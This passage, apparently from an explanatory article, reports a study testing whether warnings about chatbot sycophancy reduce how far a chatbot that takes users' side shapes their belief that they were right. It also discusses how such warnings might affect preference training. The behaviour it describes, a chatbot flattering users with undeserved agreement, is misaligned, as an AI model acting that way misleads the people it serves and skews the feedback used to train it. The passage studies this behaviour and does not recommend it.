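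The warnings may still have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly. The 95% confidence interval for the strongest warning's effect on people's belief that they were right ran from −0.20 to +0.02 standard deviations, which includes reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for, and the researchers suggest that sycophancy may influence people through those feelings.

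A warning could still affect preference training, because people's votes depend on what they think of a reply, not whether they follow its advice. But these warnings mention only undeserved agreement. Like managers warned about leniency, users who read them might become suspicious of deserved praise and too trusting of polite, empty objections. The results can't show whether that happens, because everyone in this study talked to a chatbot that took their side.
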